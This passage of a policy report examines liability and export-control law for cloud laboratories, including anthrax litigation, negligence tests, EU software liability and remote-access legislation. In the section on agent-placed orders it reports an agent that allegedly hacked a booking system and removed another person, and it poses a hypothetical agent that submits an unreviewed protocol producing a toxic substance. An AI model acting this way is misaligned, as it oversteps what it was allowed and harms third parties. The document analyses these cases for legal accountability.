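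A careless provider is more likely to face charges for lesser offences. Section 175 allows up to ten years in prison for knowingly possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. A separate statute allows up to five years for knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration. Neither offence requires a plan to make a weapon, but the provider must know what it has, so it would not normally be guilty if a customer sent it a mislabelled tube.

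Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent. If an agent produced something dangerous that nobody had asked for or noticed, perhaps nobody would have committed a weapons offence, and the victim would have to rely on civil law.

### Negligence and the anthrax case

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused their loss as a result. Duty is the first obstacle, because a cloud lab has no relationship with a stranger whom its customer later harms.

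The most useful US precedent comes from the anthrax letters of 2001. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Florida, died after inhaling anthrax from one of them. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the strain came from the government's army laboratory at Fort Detrick, that both defendants had weak security, and that samples had been missing from the army laboratory since as early as 1992. The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger from a criminal it couldn't control. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the Florida Supreme Court to decide whether state law imposed such a duty.

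The Florida court ruled for the family in October 2008, by four votes to one. Writing for the majority in *United States v. Stevens*, Anstead (2008) held that a laboratory that makes, grows, tests or handles "ultrahazardous" materials owes the public reasonable care to stop others from intercepting and spreading them. Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must act with reasonable care, and the duty grows with the risk. The court also distinguished acts from omissions. A laboratory that chooses to work with anthrax has created a new danger, unlike a bystander, who usually has no duty to prevent a crime.

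A cloud lab that grows a dangerous pathogen for a customer seems to fit this reasoning, since it does the work itself. But the ruling interprets only Florida law, and it concerns materials that someone intercepts, not an experiment that a customer orders. "Ultrahazardous" plainly covers anthrax but probably not most of what cloud labs handle. The dissenting judge, Wells, would have limited the duty to people the lab should recognize as likely to be injured by contact with the material.

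The court also assumed for the sake of argument that the family's allegations were true, and decided only that they could go ahead with their claim. In July 2011 the United States (2011) was still asking the trial court to end the case, arguing in part that the family couldn't show the government's conduct had caused the death. The government settled for $2.5 million later that year, so no court ruled on whether the army laboratory had been negligent.

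### How careful is careful enough?

A court would next compare the provider's precautions with those of a reasonable lab. It would have little evidence of what is reasonable, because cloud labs have no common standard. Even for DNA orders, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) found that two sets of voluntary screening guidance were not identical, though a court can treat such guidance as evidence of what reasonable companies do.

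Without one, the two sides might argue about costs. American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the amount by which it would reduce the chance of harm, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that screening protocols costs a lab $200,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $500 million disaster by one in 1,000. Then *P* × *L* is $500,000, and a lab that doesn't screen is negligent. If screening reduces the chance by only one in 10,000, *P* × *L* is $50,000 and the lab can reasonably do without it. With no known cases of misuse, nobody can say which figure is closer, so the result might depend on whose expert the jury believed.

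A provider that advertised privacy might also struggle to convince a jury that its ignorance of a customer's experiment was reasonable. In 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed privacy as one of the two advantages of cloud labs over contract research organizations, whose customers have to explain what experiments they want.

### Did the lab cause the harm?

The victim must show that the harm probably would not have happened if the lab had taken proper care. This requirement could defeat many claims even when the victim can prove that the lab owed a duty of care and was careless. Suppose a lab did no screening, but a good system would have caught only 20% of malicious orders involving something new. Screening probably would not have prevented the injury, so the victim would lose in most courts. The claim would be much stronger if the order involved a listed toxin that any competent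 check would have caught.

Harm is also harder to trace to a lab that returned only data. If the customer used the results to improve a substance made elsewhere, the victim would have to show that the data made a difference. The lab's machine logs could help establish what the lab contributed, if it had kept them.

A deliberate crime by someone else, such as a customer, can break the legal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the injury, but usually not if the risk of that crime was the reason for taking care. The Florida court in Stevens drew on an earlier case in which criminals attacked a British tourist in a rental car. The car's licence plate marked it as a rental, and the company allegedly should have known that criminals in parts of Miami were targeting such cars. An appeals court allowed the tourist's claim to proceed. By the same reasoning, a cloud lab that had adopted screening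 to prevent misuse by customers could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable. But if a customer deceived a careful lab, the lab would not have been negligent.

### Liability without carelessness

Some activities, such as blasting with dynamite, are so dangerous that courts make whoever carries them out pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Wells thought this rule, known as strict liability, should apply to laboratories that handle ultrahazardous materials.

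A New York trial court was much less receptive in *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*. People who had caught COVID-19 or lost relatives to it sued a research organization, claiming that the virus came from a laboratory. The court dismissed all their claims, including the one for strict liability. It reasoned that laboratory accidents are rare, a laboratory is an appropriate place for research, reasonable care can remove the risk, and coronavirus research is very valuable to society. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group, filed a brief in the appeal. The group feared that later courts would read the decision as exempting all scientific research, and argued for strict liability when researchers study potential pandemic pathogens at an inadequate biosafety level.

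Under either view, a cloud lab that measures how well an enzyme works is not carrying out an abnormally dangerous activity. One that grows a potential pandemic virus without proper containment is the best candidate for strict liability. The New York court's point about reasonable care is less convincing for deliberate misuse than for accidents. If even a good screening system misses most new threats, care can't remove the risk, which favours strict liability. But courts have disagreed about whether strict liability applies when a third party caused the harm on purpose.

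Injured people can also sue under product liability law without proving ordinary carelessness, but in the United States it generally covers products, not services. A lab that sells a measurement is providing a service, while a lab that makes and ships engineered bacteria looks more like a manufacturer. It is unclear whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas it expressed. A claim that an AI agent wrote a dangerous protocol might be treated as a complaint about either.

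### The EU's new rules on software

The EU has settled part of this question. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. People injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect existed or that it caused the harm when technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the victim on the grounds that someone else's act contributed to the harm.

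The directive doesn't cover services, except digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the traffic data for a navigation system. A cloud lab that runs an experiment and returns a spreadsheet is providing a service, so a victim would normally have to sue the lab under a member state's ordinary liability law. A lab that manufactures a substance and supplies it commercially could be liable under the directive as the manufacturer.

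AI developers may also escape liability. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a developer could argue that its agent works properly as software and that the protocol the agent wrote is only information. The victim could reply that an agent that writes and submits dangerous protocols is defective. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, which would rule out claims against some makers of downloadable models. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

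### Contracts between provider and customer

The provider and the customer can agree by contract which of them bears the cost of harm. If a customer of Emerald Cloud Lab lied about a sample, the company could claim for breach of the customer's promise to describe samples truthfully. A provider could also ask the customer for an indemnity, a promise to repay whatever the provider has to pay others. Customers have claims too, for example if a provider damages their samples or leaks a confidential protocol.

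A provider can use its customer contract to limit what it owes the customer, but not what it owes a stranger poisoned by an experiment, who never signed the contract. An indemnity from the customer protects the provider only if the customer can pay, and a malicious customer may have no money or may have disappeared. Providers therefore have reason to check whether a customer has insurance before they accept hazardous work.

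### An order placed by an AI agent

Suppose a start-up asks its AI agent to improve a natural pesticide. Using the start-up's account, the agent buys a gene from a DNA supplier and sends a cloud lab a protocol that nobody at the start-up has read. The protocol passes the lab's checks, and the lab makes the pesticide in bacteria and ships it. The new version turns out to be toxic to people. A package leaks, and a courier becomes seriously ill.

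The start-up is the obvious first defendant. The courier can't sue the agent, which has no legal personality or money, and in the United States an automated order can bind a customer even if no person reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. The start-up's best defence would be that it could not have foreseen what the agent did. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) describes a smaller case in Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. As such incidents become better known, users will find it harder to argue that they were unforeseeable.

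The lab would point out that the protocol passed its checks. That would help only if the checks were reasonable, and a court would probably expect more than a feasibility check before the lab shipped a new substance. If the lab had required a person to approve the shipment, the court would probably want to know what information that person saw before approving it.

The AI developer might face claims for negligence, product liability or public nuisance, according to a RAND report cited in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025). The developer might invoke Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect a developer whose model wrote the harmful content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court didn't decide the question. Ryan Calo, a law professor at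 the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts that saw AI as socially useful were unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Without strict liability, the courier would have to prove that the developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding the model.

The DNA supplier has the strongest defence if it screened the gene properly and the gene matched nothing dangerous. Skipping the screening would weaken its position. In 2022, EBRC still listed who is ultimately liable for harm from synthetic DNA among the questions policymakers had to resolve.

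| Party | Likely basis of a claim | Main defence | Untested in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Negligent supervision of the agent | It could not foresee what the agent did | How closely a customer must supervise a laboratory agent |
| Provider | Negligent screening or shipping; product liability for the pesticide | Its checks were reasonable | What counts as reasonable protocol screening |
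| AI developer | Negligence or a defective product | The customer chose how to use the agent | Whether a protocol written by AI counts as a product or as information |
| DNA supplier | Negligent screening | The gene passed a proper check | Whether it must look beyond the lab to the person who wanted the gene |

If the start-up had deliberately used the agent to poison someone, it would clearly be liable. The provider, developer and supplier would then argue that the start-up's crime was the real cause of the harm.

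A court might divide responsibility among several defendants. Suppose the courier loses $10 million and a jury assigns 60% of the blame to the start-up, 25% to the provider, 10% to the developer and 5% to the supplier. If the start-up is bankrupt, how much the courier can recover depends on state law. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the courier gets $4 million. In states where any defendant may have to pay the full amount, the courier can collect all $10 million from the provider or the developer, which must then try to recover the rest from the others. The second rule gives wealthy companies a reason to care who else is involved in an experiment.

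Proving who did what may be the hardest part. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say accountability is diffuse when agents act across institutions. They recommend keeping an auditable record of each run, including the plan, the agent's actions, the model versions and any human approvals. With that record, the courier could see whether the dangerous change came from the start-up's request or the agent's design. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without looking inside an AI system, as when a driverless car runs a red light. Fault is harder to infer from a toxic pesticide, because experiments can go wrong even when everyone has been careful.

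### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

Liability is supposed to make companies take care by making them pay for harm. This works poorly when the harm is larger than everything the company owns. Take the screening system that cost $200,000 a year and reduced the chance of a $500 million disaster by one in 1,000, and suppose that the lab has assets of $20 million:

- expected saving for society: 0.001 × $500 million = $500,000 a year
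- expected saving for the lab: 0.001 × $20 million = $20,000 a year

Screening is worth the money for society but not for the lab, which would go bankrupt after paying $20 million in damages and leave the other $480 million unpaid. Raising the damages to $5 billion would not change the lab's incentive to screen. A drug company with billions in assets would have a much stronger financial reason to do so.

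A real manager would also care about prison, reputation and other people's lives, so the example understates the lab's motives. Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, found limited knowledge of the incentives that liability creates for laboratories and of whether those incentives change behaviour. The same shortage of money also affects victims after the harm occurs. Pace and Dixon (2017), in *Assigning Responsibility Following a Catastrophe*, warned planners that the most obvious wealthy defendant might no longer exist.

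### Proposals for reform

The main proposals on liability come from debates about AI, gene synthesis and research on dangerous pathogens. None appears to have been drafted for cloud labs, though legislators could adapt them.

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all claims if it meets a stated standard. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) discusses this approach for AI agents. ARI calls ordinary liability the "stick" and immunity in exchange for preventive measures the "carrot". RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion, lists safe harbors among six possible tools for governing AI.

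The most relevant proposal comes from Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who want to clarify AI companies' liability for biological harm. A federal centre would set biosecurity standards for AI models, and NIST would accredit private evaluators to certify companies that met them. They expect courts to accept a certificate as strong evidence of good practice. They prefer this to California's SB 813, which as introduced would have presumed that a certified AI developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. They feared that developers would choose the most lenient certifier under that bill.

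For cloud labs, the same idea could mean presuming that a lab took reasonable care if it passed regular independent tests of its screening. The presumption should not apply if the lab ignored a warning or broke its own procedures. Small labs might benefit most, because they would know in advance what they had to do. But a weak standard could protect labs that did the minimum and leave victims without compensation. The presumption would also give little incentive to the lab in the example, which already expects to avoid paying most of the damages.

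Congress has created a similar safe harbor before. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits liability after a terrorist attack for sellers of antiterrorism technologies and services that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. A cloud lab might apply for approval of its screening system, though it is unclear whether the system would qualify.

A legislature could instead impose strict liability for specified experiments. Victims would then not have to argue over whether a lab's screening was reasonable, and labs would have a reason to consider precautions beyond those in existing standards. However, strict liability would not help when a lab has too few assets to pay damages, and it could discourage labs from valuable work on diseases. It would be easier to justify for growing dangerous pathogens than for all cloud lab experiments.

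Compulsory insurance can cover damage that the liable party couldn't pay for. After the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford University, proposed combining strict liability for such research with insurance that scientists would have to buy as part of their grants. Cotton-Barratt, one of the researchers behind the idea, compared this to compulsory car insurance, which exists because some drivers couldn't pay for the damage they cause. Kevin Esvelt also recommended liability and insurance for catastrophic outcomes in a 2022 paper published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

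In the example, a policy that covered $300 million of damage could change the lab's decision. If screening reduced the insurer's expected payout by $300,000 a year and the insurer lowered the premium by the same amount, the lab would save money by screening. Cover of $100 million would not be enough, because the premium would fall by only $100,000. The insurer would also have to check that the lab was screening, or the lab could take the discount and become careless. *LawAI Research Notes I*, a memo on AI liability, warns that compulsory insurance can have side effects of this kind.

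Insurers may not want to sell so much cover for a risk with no claims history. NTI has proposed working with insurers, and the reinsurers that insure them, on standards for reducing biological risk. A government could also copy the US system for nuclear power, in which each plant buys private insurance and all plants contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. But a handful of cloud labs could not raise much money, so contract research organizations or the government would have to contribute too.

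The Future of Humanity Institute proposed instead that researchers pay a public body the expected cost of the harm their work might cause. The charge would apply even when nobody could later be held liable, so it could cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Someone would have to estimate the risk of each kind of experiment, and for cloud labs those estimates would be little better than guesses.

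Statutory damages are amounts set by law that a claimant can recover without proving the size of their loss. A related approach is to let the government collect a fixed penalty when a company breaks a rule, whether or not anyone is hurt. S. 3741, written for DNA suppliers, would let the Attorney General seek up to $750,000 from a company. A penalty of that size for failing to screen would make the $200,000 system worth buying if the lab thought its annual chance of being caught was above about 27%. This would do more to make a small lab careful than the prospect of a $500 million lawsuit, because the lab could afford to pay the penalty and inspectors could catch a failure to screen long before a disaster. But it would require a legal duty to screen and someone to check that labs comply. Victims would receive nothing unless the law gave them a share of the penalty or a claim of their own.

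## Do export controls cover lab robots and remote experiments?

Export controls require government permission before specified goods, software, technology or assistance go abroad. They cover some machines in a cloud lab, including DNA synthesizers that make long sequences, but generally not the liquid-handling robots that do much of the lab's work. They also cover dangerous organisms and chemicals, and some data. But the controls mostly regulate things that cross a border, so a customer abroad who sends only instructions and receives only results can often use a cloud lab without anyone needing a licence.

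### Machines on the control lists

The main international lists come from the Australia Group, an informal group of 43 participants, including the EU and all its member states, that coordinates export controls on items relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The lists have no legal force until governments write them into national law, which takes time. Members took up controls on software for DNA synthesizers at a meeting in May 2021, and the Commerce Department's export control office added them to US rules that October (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List*, 2021).

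The lists mostly define equipment by what it can do. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes or cells, if it holds at least 20 litres and can work without spreading aerosols. An exporter can check such figures against a data sheet without guessing the buyer's intent. But many of the thresholds suit production better than research, and a cloud lab that works with drops of liquid has little need for a fermenter that large.

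Four entries come closest to laboratory automation:

- **Nucleic acid synthesizers:** automated or partly automated machines designed to make continuous DNA or RNA more than 500 letters long. The entry includes software designed for these machines that can turn digital sequence data into working genetic elements.
- **Peptide synthesizers:** automated or partly automated machines that can make at least one millimole of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. That is roughly a gram of a peptide ten amino acids long.
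- **Isolators:** sealed work chambers with negative pressure and filtered air, whatever the manufacturer calls them.
- **Fermenter controllers:** units that monitor and control two or more conditions at once, such as temperature and acidity, in a fermenter on the list.

The Australia Group's synthesizer entry used to cover only machines designed to make sequences longer than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5% in a single run. The US entry had the same wording in 2021, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software*. Until every member adopts the new threshold, a machine that makes 1,000-letter sequences could need an export licence in one Australia Group country but not in another.

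The biological equipment list has no entry for general liquid-handling robots. A robot built into a listed isolator might need a licence, but only because of the isolator. This leaves a gap, because general-purpose robots can do some of the work of specialized machines. In the tests described earlier, a liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model. The synthesizer entry covers machines "designed to" make long sequences, whereas such a robot is designed to move liquids.

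Adding every liquid-handling robot to the list would close the gap, but it would also burden sales to many hospitals and ordinary laboratories. Existing law still gives governments some control over unlisted robots, since a seller may need a licence if the robot is going to an embargoed country or a restricted buyer, or if the seller knows it is for a weapons program.

Automation also makes it harder to measure capacity. For peptide synthesizers, the list uses the combined capacity of all the vessels that a machine can run in parallel. The fermenter threshold applies to each fermenter separately, so a lab with dozens of small ones could stay below it. The Australia Group does not control these smaller fermenters, but its experts propose warning industry about them, especially when a customer orders many or wants to combine them.

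### The US rule of January 2025

The United States added controls of its own in *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use Concerns About Biotechnology* (2025), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 16 January 2025. It covers two kinds of instrument:

- flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure individual cells, if they have at least 26 detectors or channels or are specially designed for spectral analysis
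- liquid chromatography mass spectrometers specially designed for "top-down" proteomics, which studies whole proteins rather than fragments

The rule also covers the technology for developing or producing these instruments, but it excludes instruments that US regulators have cleared as medical devices. Exporters don't need a licence to ship to a group of mostly allied countries, and an exception allows many shipments elsewhere. Officials presume that they will refuse licences for exports to China, Russia and some other countries.

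The Commerce Department was concerned that a country could use the large, high-quality biological datasets these instruments produce to train AI systems for military purposes, including human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces and possibly biological weapons. But the rule controls the instruments and the knowledge of how to make them, not the data they produce. A foreign company that couldn't import one of these cytometers might still be able to send cells to an American cloud lab that owned one and download the results.

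The department issued the rule in interim form and took comments until 17 March 2025. In February 2025, WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025) found that most of the export controls from President Biden's last weeks seemed to be unaffected by President Trump's freeze on new regulations. The rule does not appear to have been finalized or repealed since, so the interim version is probably still in force.

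### What crosses a border in a remote experiment

Brockmann and colleagues examined which parts of a cloud lab order might count as exports. They relied on the Australia Group's definitions and on the EU's dual-use regulation, which many countries outside the group have adopted or used as a template. "Dual-use" items have both civilian and military uses.

Physical samples are the simplest case. A customer who sends a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical ingredient to a lab abroad may need a licence, and so may a lab that ships a listed product back. The EU mostly does not treat shipments between its members as exports, so a French customer might send a sample to a Dutch lab without a licence but need one to send it to Singapore. Countries outside the Australia Group may have different lists.

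Technical data are harder to classify. The Australia Group defines technology as "specific information necessary for" developing, producing or using a product, and its lists control technology directly associated with listed organisms, toxins and equipment. The customer's protocol, the interim measurements and the final report could each contain controlled technology. Brockmann and colleagues think that a customer's instructions for laboratory tasks are unlikely to qualify. A report that showed how to produce a listed toxin would be more likely to. But someone has to decide whether the information is required for a controlled purpose, and governments lack clear guidelines for this. Two Australia Group members could therefore reach different conclusions about the same data.

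Most providers keep their software on their own servers and let customers use it through a browser, which is called software as a service. The Australia Group defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission" out of the country, and these customers never receive a copy of the software. The EU's legal definition also includes making software available electronically to someone outside the EU. Governments disagree about whether browser access is an export, so a provider might need a licence in one country but not in another.

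That disagreement matters only if the software is controlled. Brockmann and colleagues found no entry on the chemical or biological equipment lists for software that runs a cloud lab. The biological list does cover software for listed DNA synthesizers, and some countries might also control AI programs that predict protein structures or design molecules.

Rules on technical assistance cover help rather than objects or files. The Australia Group's examples include instruction, training and consulting. The EU and most members of the group use a broader definition, which includes technical support for development or testing and "any other technical service". An automated experiment doesn't fit either definition easily, but the broader one makes it easier to argue that the lab is assisting its customer. The argument is stronger if the provider's staff help design the experiment, as they often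 do for new customers. It is unclear whether the same advice from a provider's AI agent would count as technical assistance.

Catch-all controls apply to goods, software and technology that are not on any control list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, or the government has told it, that an item may be destined for a chemical or biological weapons program. These controls are especially important for new substances, because regulators cannot list them in advance. EU law also lets member states require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion, so the same doubts about a customer could trigger a licence requirement in one EU country but not in another. A provider may know little beyond what the customer has told it, unless a government shares intelligence.

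### The exemption for basic research

The Australia Group exempts basic scientific research from its controls on technology, so that scientists can discuss such work with foreign colleagues without applying for licences. It defines this research as work done "principally to acquire new knowledge" of fundamental principles or observable facts, not mainly for a specific practical purpose. It also exempts information that is already public.

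Brockmann and colleagues think some early-stage results could be exempt, including improved DNA sequences and molecular structures. They place these at technology readiness levels 1 to 3, on a scale that runs from 1 (a basic principle has been observed) to 9 (a proven system is in use). Level 3 is roughly a proof of concept in the laboratory, so a result such as data showing which enzyme works fastest is still far from a product.

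However, the definition depends on the work's purpose, not on how advanced it is. A drug company that tests 50 molecules to find the best medicine has a practical aim from the first experiment, and so does a covert weapons project. The exemption may therefore be narrower than the readiness scale suggests. A provider usually can't confirm the purpose, so it may be tempted to treat all early-stage work as exempt.

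In the United States, the results of "fundamental research" fall outside export rules if the researchers intend to publish them and haven't accepted restrictions on doing so. A company's secret study of how a protein folds might count as basic research under the Australia Group's definition but fail the US test. A university's applied project might pass the US test but not meet the Australia Group's definition.

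### A customer abroad who receives only data

Suppose a company outside the EU and the United States asks a cloud lab to make 50 variants of a protein and measure how strongly each binds to human cells. The protein is not on any control list. The lab makes the genes on its own synthesizer, runs the tests, destroys the samples and returns a spreadsheet, so no physical item crosses a border. The customer will keep the spreadsheet secret.

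A cloud lab's synthesizer may be on the Australia Group list, but it stays in the lab when customers use it remotely. The US position on computing is fairly clear, and *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department does not consider cloud computing services to be exports. By the same reasoning, a foreign customer who uses an American synthesizer remotely has not imported it.

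| Part of the order | Lab in the EU | Lab in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the synthesizer | Probably not an export | Probably not an export |
| Browser access to software | May need a licence if the software is listed and the member state counts access as an export | Probably not an export if the customer receives no copy |
| Spreadsheet of results | Licence needed if it contains controlled technology or a catch-all control applies | The same, but secret results can't count as fundamental research |
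| Running the experiment | Might count as technical assistance, depending on the item and its intended use | Illegal without a licence if the lab knows it may assist a weapons program |

If the order were as harmless as it looked, neither lab would be likely to need a licence. That would change if the protein were a listed toxin, because the spreadsheet might then contain technology for developing or producing it.

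The answer would also change if the customer were working for a weapons program. In the EU, a lab would need a licence to send even unlisted technology if its government had warned it about the customer. If the lab found out by itself, it would have to notify the authorities, who would decide whether to require a licence. The EU's rule on technical assistance works in a similar way but covers only assistance related to listed items, unless a member state extends it to unlisted ones.

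US law also has a catch-all control, and adds a rule for "US persons". These include American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States. Without a licence, they may not support the development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Support includes performing a contract or service that they know may assist such work. The rule therefore covers a data-only experiment even if no controlled item crosses a border, and it applies to an American scientist employed by a foreign cloud lab.

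Of all the export rules, this one best fits what a cloud lab does, which is to provide a service. Its weakness is that it depends on what the lab knows. As with the criminal weapons offences, a lab that deliberately ignores the facts can still be liable, but one that sincerely believes a good cover story has not broken the rule. The rule is therefore better at stopping a provider that is complicit, or that the government has warned, than at protecting a provider from deception.

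### Would a law on remote access cover laboratories?

The *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of American technology as well as for exports. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the argument as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". He and the other speakers were worried about Chinese companies renting advanced AI chips through cloud computing services, and none of them mentioned laboratories.

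The bill's text is much broader than the debate about it. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item that is somewhere else and subject to US export law. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A flow cytometer covered by the January 2025 rule could qualify, as could a DNA synthesizer. Even an ordinary lab robot might, because almost everything in the country is subject to US export law, including items that rarely need a licence.

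The bill would impose a duty on cloud labs only if the department wrote regulations. The department would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk it wanted to address and the likely economic effects.

Those regulations would have to define access. A customer whose code runs an instrument directly seems to have access to it, while one who emails a protocol to a technician probably does not, even though the experiment and results could be identical. If the regulations followed that distinction, a provider could avoid them by having an employee enter the commands.

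The definition also applies to foreign people wherever they are, so read literally, it could cover a foreign student in Pittsburgh who used a robot across town. A regulation with this wording could affect many university researchers who have no connection with a foreign government.

The bill would, however, fill one gap in the US-person rule. Its definition includes access on a "negligent basis", so the department might be able to penalize a lab that carelessly gave a prohibited customer access. Criminal liability would still require the same state of mind as it does now.

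The bill has not become law. The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* reports that it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging support for it and its Senate companion. In late November, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* described it as having passed only the House. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts.

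Officials have moved faster on chips alone. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department introduced licences in November 2026 for shipments of advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. By early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them had provisions on remote access, but the Remote Access Security Act was not among the three.

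Similar measures would be hard to write for laboratories. The November rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that adds up the computing power of many chips. Experiments have no comparable unit, since a single plate could matter more than a thousand others. So a rule on remote experiments would have to specify particular instruments, materials or kinds of work.

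Other parts of chip policy might be more useful. A chip licensing rule in the Federal Register requires the foreign recipient to check its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. Governments could attach the same conditions to export licenses for DNA synthesizers going to foreign cloud labs. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. The bill would let cloud computing companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. A similar provision could help cloud labs that have promised their customers confidentiality.

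### Why enforcement is difficult

A provider would have to classify results that don't yet exist when it accepts the order. An experiment on unlisted proteins might unexpectedly reveal how to make a controlled toxin. If the customer can watch measurements arrive in near real time, the data may leave the country before anyone at the lab looks at them. For higher-risk orders, the provider could hold the results until a qualified person reviews them, although customers would lose some of the speed they pay for.

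Proving a violation may be even harder. Brockmann and colleagues note that in many countries, prosecutors must show that an exporter intended to break export controls. When machines do nearly all the work after the customer submits the code, prosecutors have few human actions from which to infer intent. They might find evidence if a provider's staff had helped a customer redesign an experiment to avoid controlled materials or extra screening. An AI agent could also make the customer's intent harder to prove, because the customer might have given it only a broad goal. US officials, however, can impose civil penalties for many unlicensed exports without proving intent.

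Compliance is another weak point, because start-ups may lack the staff for it and universities have struggled with export controls for years. The usual remedy is an internal compliance program, which assigns responsibilities and sets out procedures, staff training and regular reviews. The EU and international groups that coordinate controls on nuclear and military technology have published guidance on these programs, but as of May 2025 the Australia Group had not.

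Stricter controls would burden honest researchers. The Commerce Department expected its January 2025 rule to add about 1,170 licences a year. At its estimate of just under 30 minutes per application, the paperwork would take about 580 hours a year. That figure excludes the time scientists spend working out whether they need a licence and waiting for an answer. A wait of several weeks would seriously hinder a joint project in which each experiment takes a day and determines the next one.

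The benefits would be limited too. A government that used a university as cover could choose one in a country that faces few restrictions. Export controls also do little about a customer in the same country as the lab, who can order an experiment and receive the results without exporting anything. Export controls therefore can't replace screening customers and protocols, though good screening would give a provider much of the information it needs to comply with the controls.

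### Guidance, outreach and records

Brockmann and colleagues mainly recommend helping labs understand existing controls. They want the EU to finish its guidelines on technology transfers that involve no physical shipment, with examples that biotechnology companies would recognize. They also want Australia Group members to discuss how licensing applies to each exchange between a cloud lab and its customers, and whether automated laboratories need new entries on the control lists.

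Worked examples would be most useful for data and browser software, where a careful company can read the law and still not know whether it needs a licence. Governments could publish a few typical orders and say which parts of each would need a licence. This would cost little and might prevent labs from ignoring the rules or refusing all foreign customers. National rules would still differ, so a lab with customers in several countries would still have to check each country's law.

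Brockmann and colleagues suggest that each country start its outreach by finding out which cloud labs and other biotechnology companies it has. Audits of a few companies could reveal others involved in the same transfers. Start-ups may not want to pay to attend a conference on export law, but they have more reason to come if officials will answer questions about their own business. Licensing officials could also speak at biosecurity events, whose organizers often know the researchers better than the officials do.

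The evidence for outreach is encouraging but thin. Brockmann and colleagues cite a 2014 Canadian evaluation that found awareness-raising a more cost-effective way to achieve compliance with biosecurity rules. They also mention that US cloud labs have credited cooperation with the authorities for better vetting of customers and experiments. However, the Canadian finding doesn't concern export controls, and the labs were describing their own improvements. Outreach can also help with enforcement, because a provider that officials have briefed can't later claim it was unaware of its obligations.

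After an unlicensed transfer, investigators could examine the lab's automated records to learn which instructions arrived, what the lab did with them and what results it produced. If the provider also logs downloads, they could establish what the customer received and when. A long series of orders can reveal more about their purpose than a single protocol can. For example, a customer who claimed to be developing a medicine would have trouble explaining a series of revisions that each made the protein more toxic.

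## How can rules reach customers and labs in other countries?

A cloud lab can serve customers in other countries as easily as local ones, but a government can normally send inspectors or police only within its own territory. This creates problems when a foreign customer uses a domestic lab, a domestic customer uses a foreign lab, or a provider shifts its work to a country with weaker rules.

### Who can see, stop and punish an experiment?

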